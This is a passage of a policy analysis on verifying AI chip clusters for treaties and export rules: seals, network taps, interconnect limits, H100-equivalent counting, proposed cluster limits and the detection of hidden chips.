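A tamper-evident seal or enclosure shows whether anyone has opened a server since the last inspection. If the seal is intact, the memory, links and chips inside should be the ones the inspectors recorded. Nuclear inspectors have used seals for decades, but Baker and colleagues list suitable enclosures for AI servers among the problems still unsolved. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger kind, with a secure processor attached to each chip and an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024 they estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and that operators could fit it to existing chips.

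Repairs would be a constant nuisance. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B, and attributed more than half to its GPUs or their memory. Many such faults need only a restart, but technicians would still have to open servers often in a cluster of that size. Inspectors could keep sealed spares on site and collect the broken servers at their next visit.

Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, so analysts can compare the traffic with the work the operator declared. They could in principle reveal undeclared training directly, which no hardware rating can do. Baker and colleagues regard the analysis as unsolved, and the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Taps also raise the most serious concern about secrets, because the traffic contains parts of the model. The proposed solution is to analyse the traffic on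 a small cluster that both sides have secured and release only the conclusion.

A cheaper measure is to restrict the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. Generating text sends far less data out of a group than training across groups does. At the fastest rate quoted earlier for a GB300, 128 chips would generate about a million tokens a second, which takes roughly 4 megabytes a second. Sending one full set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B at that speed would take more than two days, and training normally does this every few seconds.

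Scher and Thiergart think existing technology could do this with minor changes and without access to the operator's code. It would not stop a group of 128 chips from training a small model on its own, or from generating attempts for reinforcement learning elsewhere. But the certificate for such a cluster could include the speed of its outside connection, which inspectors could check by looking at the cables and running a simple test.

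Running a benchmark on site proves that a certain number of working chips are there. Inspectors should supply random data at the start so that the operator can't prepare answers in advance, and they should test all of a country's declared sites at the same time. A run can also show that a certificate is false if a chip beats its certified maximum. A slow run is poor evidence of low capacity, for the reasons given in the discussion of laboratory tests. The software exists, though no government appears to have used it for inspections.

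Stopping 10,000 accelerators for a two-hour test run costs $40,000 at the earlier assumption of $2 an hour per chip. Four such tests a year would cost less than 0.1 per cent of the cluster's annual rent. Fitting and maintaining sensors on every chip would probably cost much more, which is a good reason to reserve the most intrusive checks for the largest clusters.

### US bills on chip security

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks for exported chips, mainly to stop smuggling. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill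 as of 4 December, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The same package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the Match Act, which would further restrict exports of chipmaking tools.

The requirement in the Chip Security Act may turn out to be light. In March, a House committee voted 42 to 0 for an earlier version that did not force makers to add location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to set the requirement, and periodic audits at the buyer's site were one way to meet it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random, and that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand.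 Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the department could address it by ordering audits at short notice.

The chip industry's trade association called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

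On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, but it has given no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate. A vice president at an Nvidia reseller told Martin that he supported the aim of combating smuggling but worried about delays for honest customers in Malaysia.

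Both the bill and Nvidia's policy concern the location of chips, and neither would confirm a chip's performance. They could still supply the serial numbers and locations that a rating system would need.

### Writing a rating into a rule

Ratings would first determine which chips a treaty or reporting rule covers. Each operator would then declare its covered chips by serial number and site, along with their firmware version, power limit and links. An authority would look up the certified rating for each model, multiply it by the number of chips of that model and add up the results. A cluster above one total might need inspections, and one above a higher total might be illegal.

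The rule also has to cover uncertified chips. It could count each one at the highest rating of any certified chip, which would give owners a strong reason to submit new models for testing. Operators would report changes in firmware or links within a fixed period, and inspectors could treat an unreported change as a breach even if it did not affect performance.

Neither side of a treaty between rivals would accept a one-sided laboratory test like the one in the US rule on H200 exports. Staff from both countries could instead work in a joint laboratory, where each side would use its own instruments to run the same test on the same randomly chosen chips. If the readings differed by more than the instruments' stated error, they would repeat the test before anyone issued a certificate.

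A rating laboratory should be a good deal easier for both sides to agree on than the jointly trusted data centres that Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Those data centres would rerun each side's secret training work, whereas a laboratory needs only chips and public test programs. The laboratory could keep the design documents confidential and publish only the ratings.

The two sides would also have to trust the meters and other devices at each other's sites. They could agree on a simple design, make a batch, and let each side pick some at random to take apart. Opening 20 meters out of 100 would probably expose a badly compromised batch, but it would miss a single rigged meter four times out of five. So neither side should know in advance which rack a particular meter will go to.

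Chip makers would want a say in the test, and the laboratory needs their help because they usually write the fastest code for their own chips. But they could also shape the test to suit a commercial or national interest. A maker that wants a low rating could withhold its best code, so the laboratory should accept faster code from anyone, including rivals. Makers could comment on the test method but should not vote on it.

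### Counting in H100-equivalents

To add up different models, the rule needs a common unit. The number of H100-equivalents in a cluster is the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total score on a chosen measure:

H100-equivalents = sum over all models of (number of chips × score per chip ÷ score of one H100)

The result depends on which score is used. The table shows this for a mixed collection of 2,000 H100s, 2,000 H200s and 4,000 of AMD's MI325X. The TPP and memory figures again come from the makers' published specifications. The measured benchmark is MLPerf's Llama 2 fine-tuning test, on which the MI325X and H200 were equally fast in 2025. The table assumes both are 1.14 times as fast as an H100, roughly the lead Nvidia reported for the H200 in 2024.

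| Chips | By TPP | By measured fine-tuning speed | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 H200 | 2,000 | 2,280 | 2,866 |
| 4,000 MI325X | 5,285 | 4,560 | 7,164 |
| Total | 9,285 | 8,840 | 12,030 |

This cluster would exceed a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents if the treaty used memory bandwidth, but not if it used TPP or fine-tuning. The totals for TPP and fine-tuning differ by only 5 per cent, partly because the H200s count for 14 per cent more under fine-tuning than under TPP, while the MI325Xs count for 14 per cent less. The choice between TPP and fine-tuning would therefore matter a lot to a country that owned only one of these chip models.

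Nvidia's H20 is the extreme case, since 5,000 of them count as about 750 H100-equivalents by TPP but nearly 6,000 by memory bandwidth. Treaty negotiators could avoid arguing over a single score by setting two limits, one for arithmetic and one for memory bandwidth, and applying both.

Measured scores also go out of date. In the DeepSeek-R1 server test described earlier, better software nearly tripled the best reported result per GB300 in six months. If a treaty had capped each country's total score on that test, a country with only GB300s could have gone from using a third of its allowance to using almost all of it without buying any more chips.

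Scheduled revisions would partly solve this problem. The parties could fix each model's conversion factor for two years, then agree on a new test. They could run the old and new tests on the same chips to work out how to convert existing totals, so that nobody would breach a limit merely because the test had changed. New models could be counted by TPP until the next revision. TPP changes much less with software, so it is the safer choice for a treaty that its parties can't revise often, even though it doesn't account for memory.

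### Cluster limits in draft agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, three of which limit the size of a cluster as well as the total computation in a training run. These three, all from 2025, are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and others; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre. Clusters above a lower size limit would be monitored under the first proposal and would need a license under the other two. Clusters above a higher limit would be illegal.

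| Proposal | Limit | Consequence | H100s at 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | 16 H100s | monitoring | 16 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s | licence | 101 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP/s | licence | 1,011 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 FLOP/s | ban | 10,106 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^20 FLOP/s | ban | 101,061 |

The conversion in the last column uses the H100's dense 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits, half as many chips would reach the same FLOP/s limit, so any such limit has to specify the precision.

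The lowest limit is only two ordinary servers. Its supporters can argue that falling compute needs will make small clusters dangerous, and that a low limit stops operators from splitting a large cluster into many small ones. But it would also create a very large number of sites to monitor. Many universities and medium-sized companies would have to register their machines, and testing them all on site would be impractical.

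### Hidden chips

A rating covers only hardware that somebody has declared or found. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding existing ones that a country has hidden. They argue that finding hidden chips fails first as limits get lower.

Monitoring known chips gets more expensive as limits fall, but it remains possible because inspectors monitor each chip individually. If the inspectors' methods leave too much doubt, they can have the site switched off. New chips are fairly easy to track as long as so few factories make them, and in the worst case governments could halt production. A much lower limit might eventually make a secret chip factory worthwhile, but the factory would be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

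Hidden clusters have no such backstop. The limit for reliable satellite detection mentioned earlier, about 10 MW or 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes from a single open study. Its automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and think that even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if somebody were.

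As chips become more efficient, more H100-equivalents fit under the 10 MW detection limit. The 10 MW figure allows about 1 kilowatt for each H100, including the rest of the server. If a GB300 needs 2 kilowatts on the same basis, 5,000 of them would fit within 10 MW. The GB300's 4-bit peak gives it a TPP of 60,000, so those 5,000 would count as about 19,000 H100-equivalents.

Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough to investigate one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, enough to run about 100 H100s, but millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power.

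Another approach is to use sales records to compare the number of chips ever made with the number declared. Epoch's public research left about 4.5 million frontier chips untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could find the owners of most of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, three times the highest training limit in any of the proposals.

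Ratings would help a little with this comparison, because they show how much computing power a gap in the records represents. But if the limit were low, the count would have to be extremely accurate. An error of 1 per cent in a count of 20.2 million chips is 202,000 chips, enough for more than 12,000 clusters of 16. Broken and scrapped chips would add to the uncertainty unless owners had to return them or prove they had destroyed them.

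For small clusters, inspectors would have to depend heavily on people who know about them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, with plenty of precedent, though how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such a reward could tempt one of the hundreds of people who build and run a large secret data centre, but two servers in a basement might need only one loyal technician.
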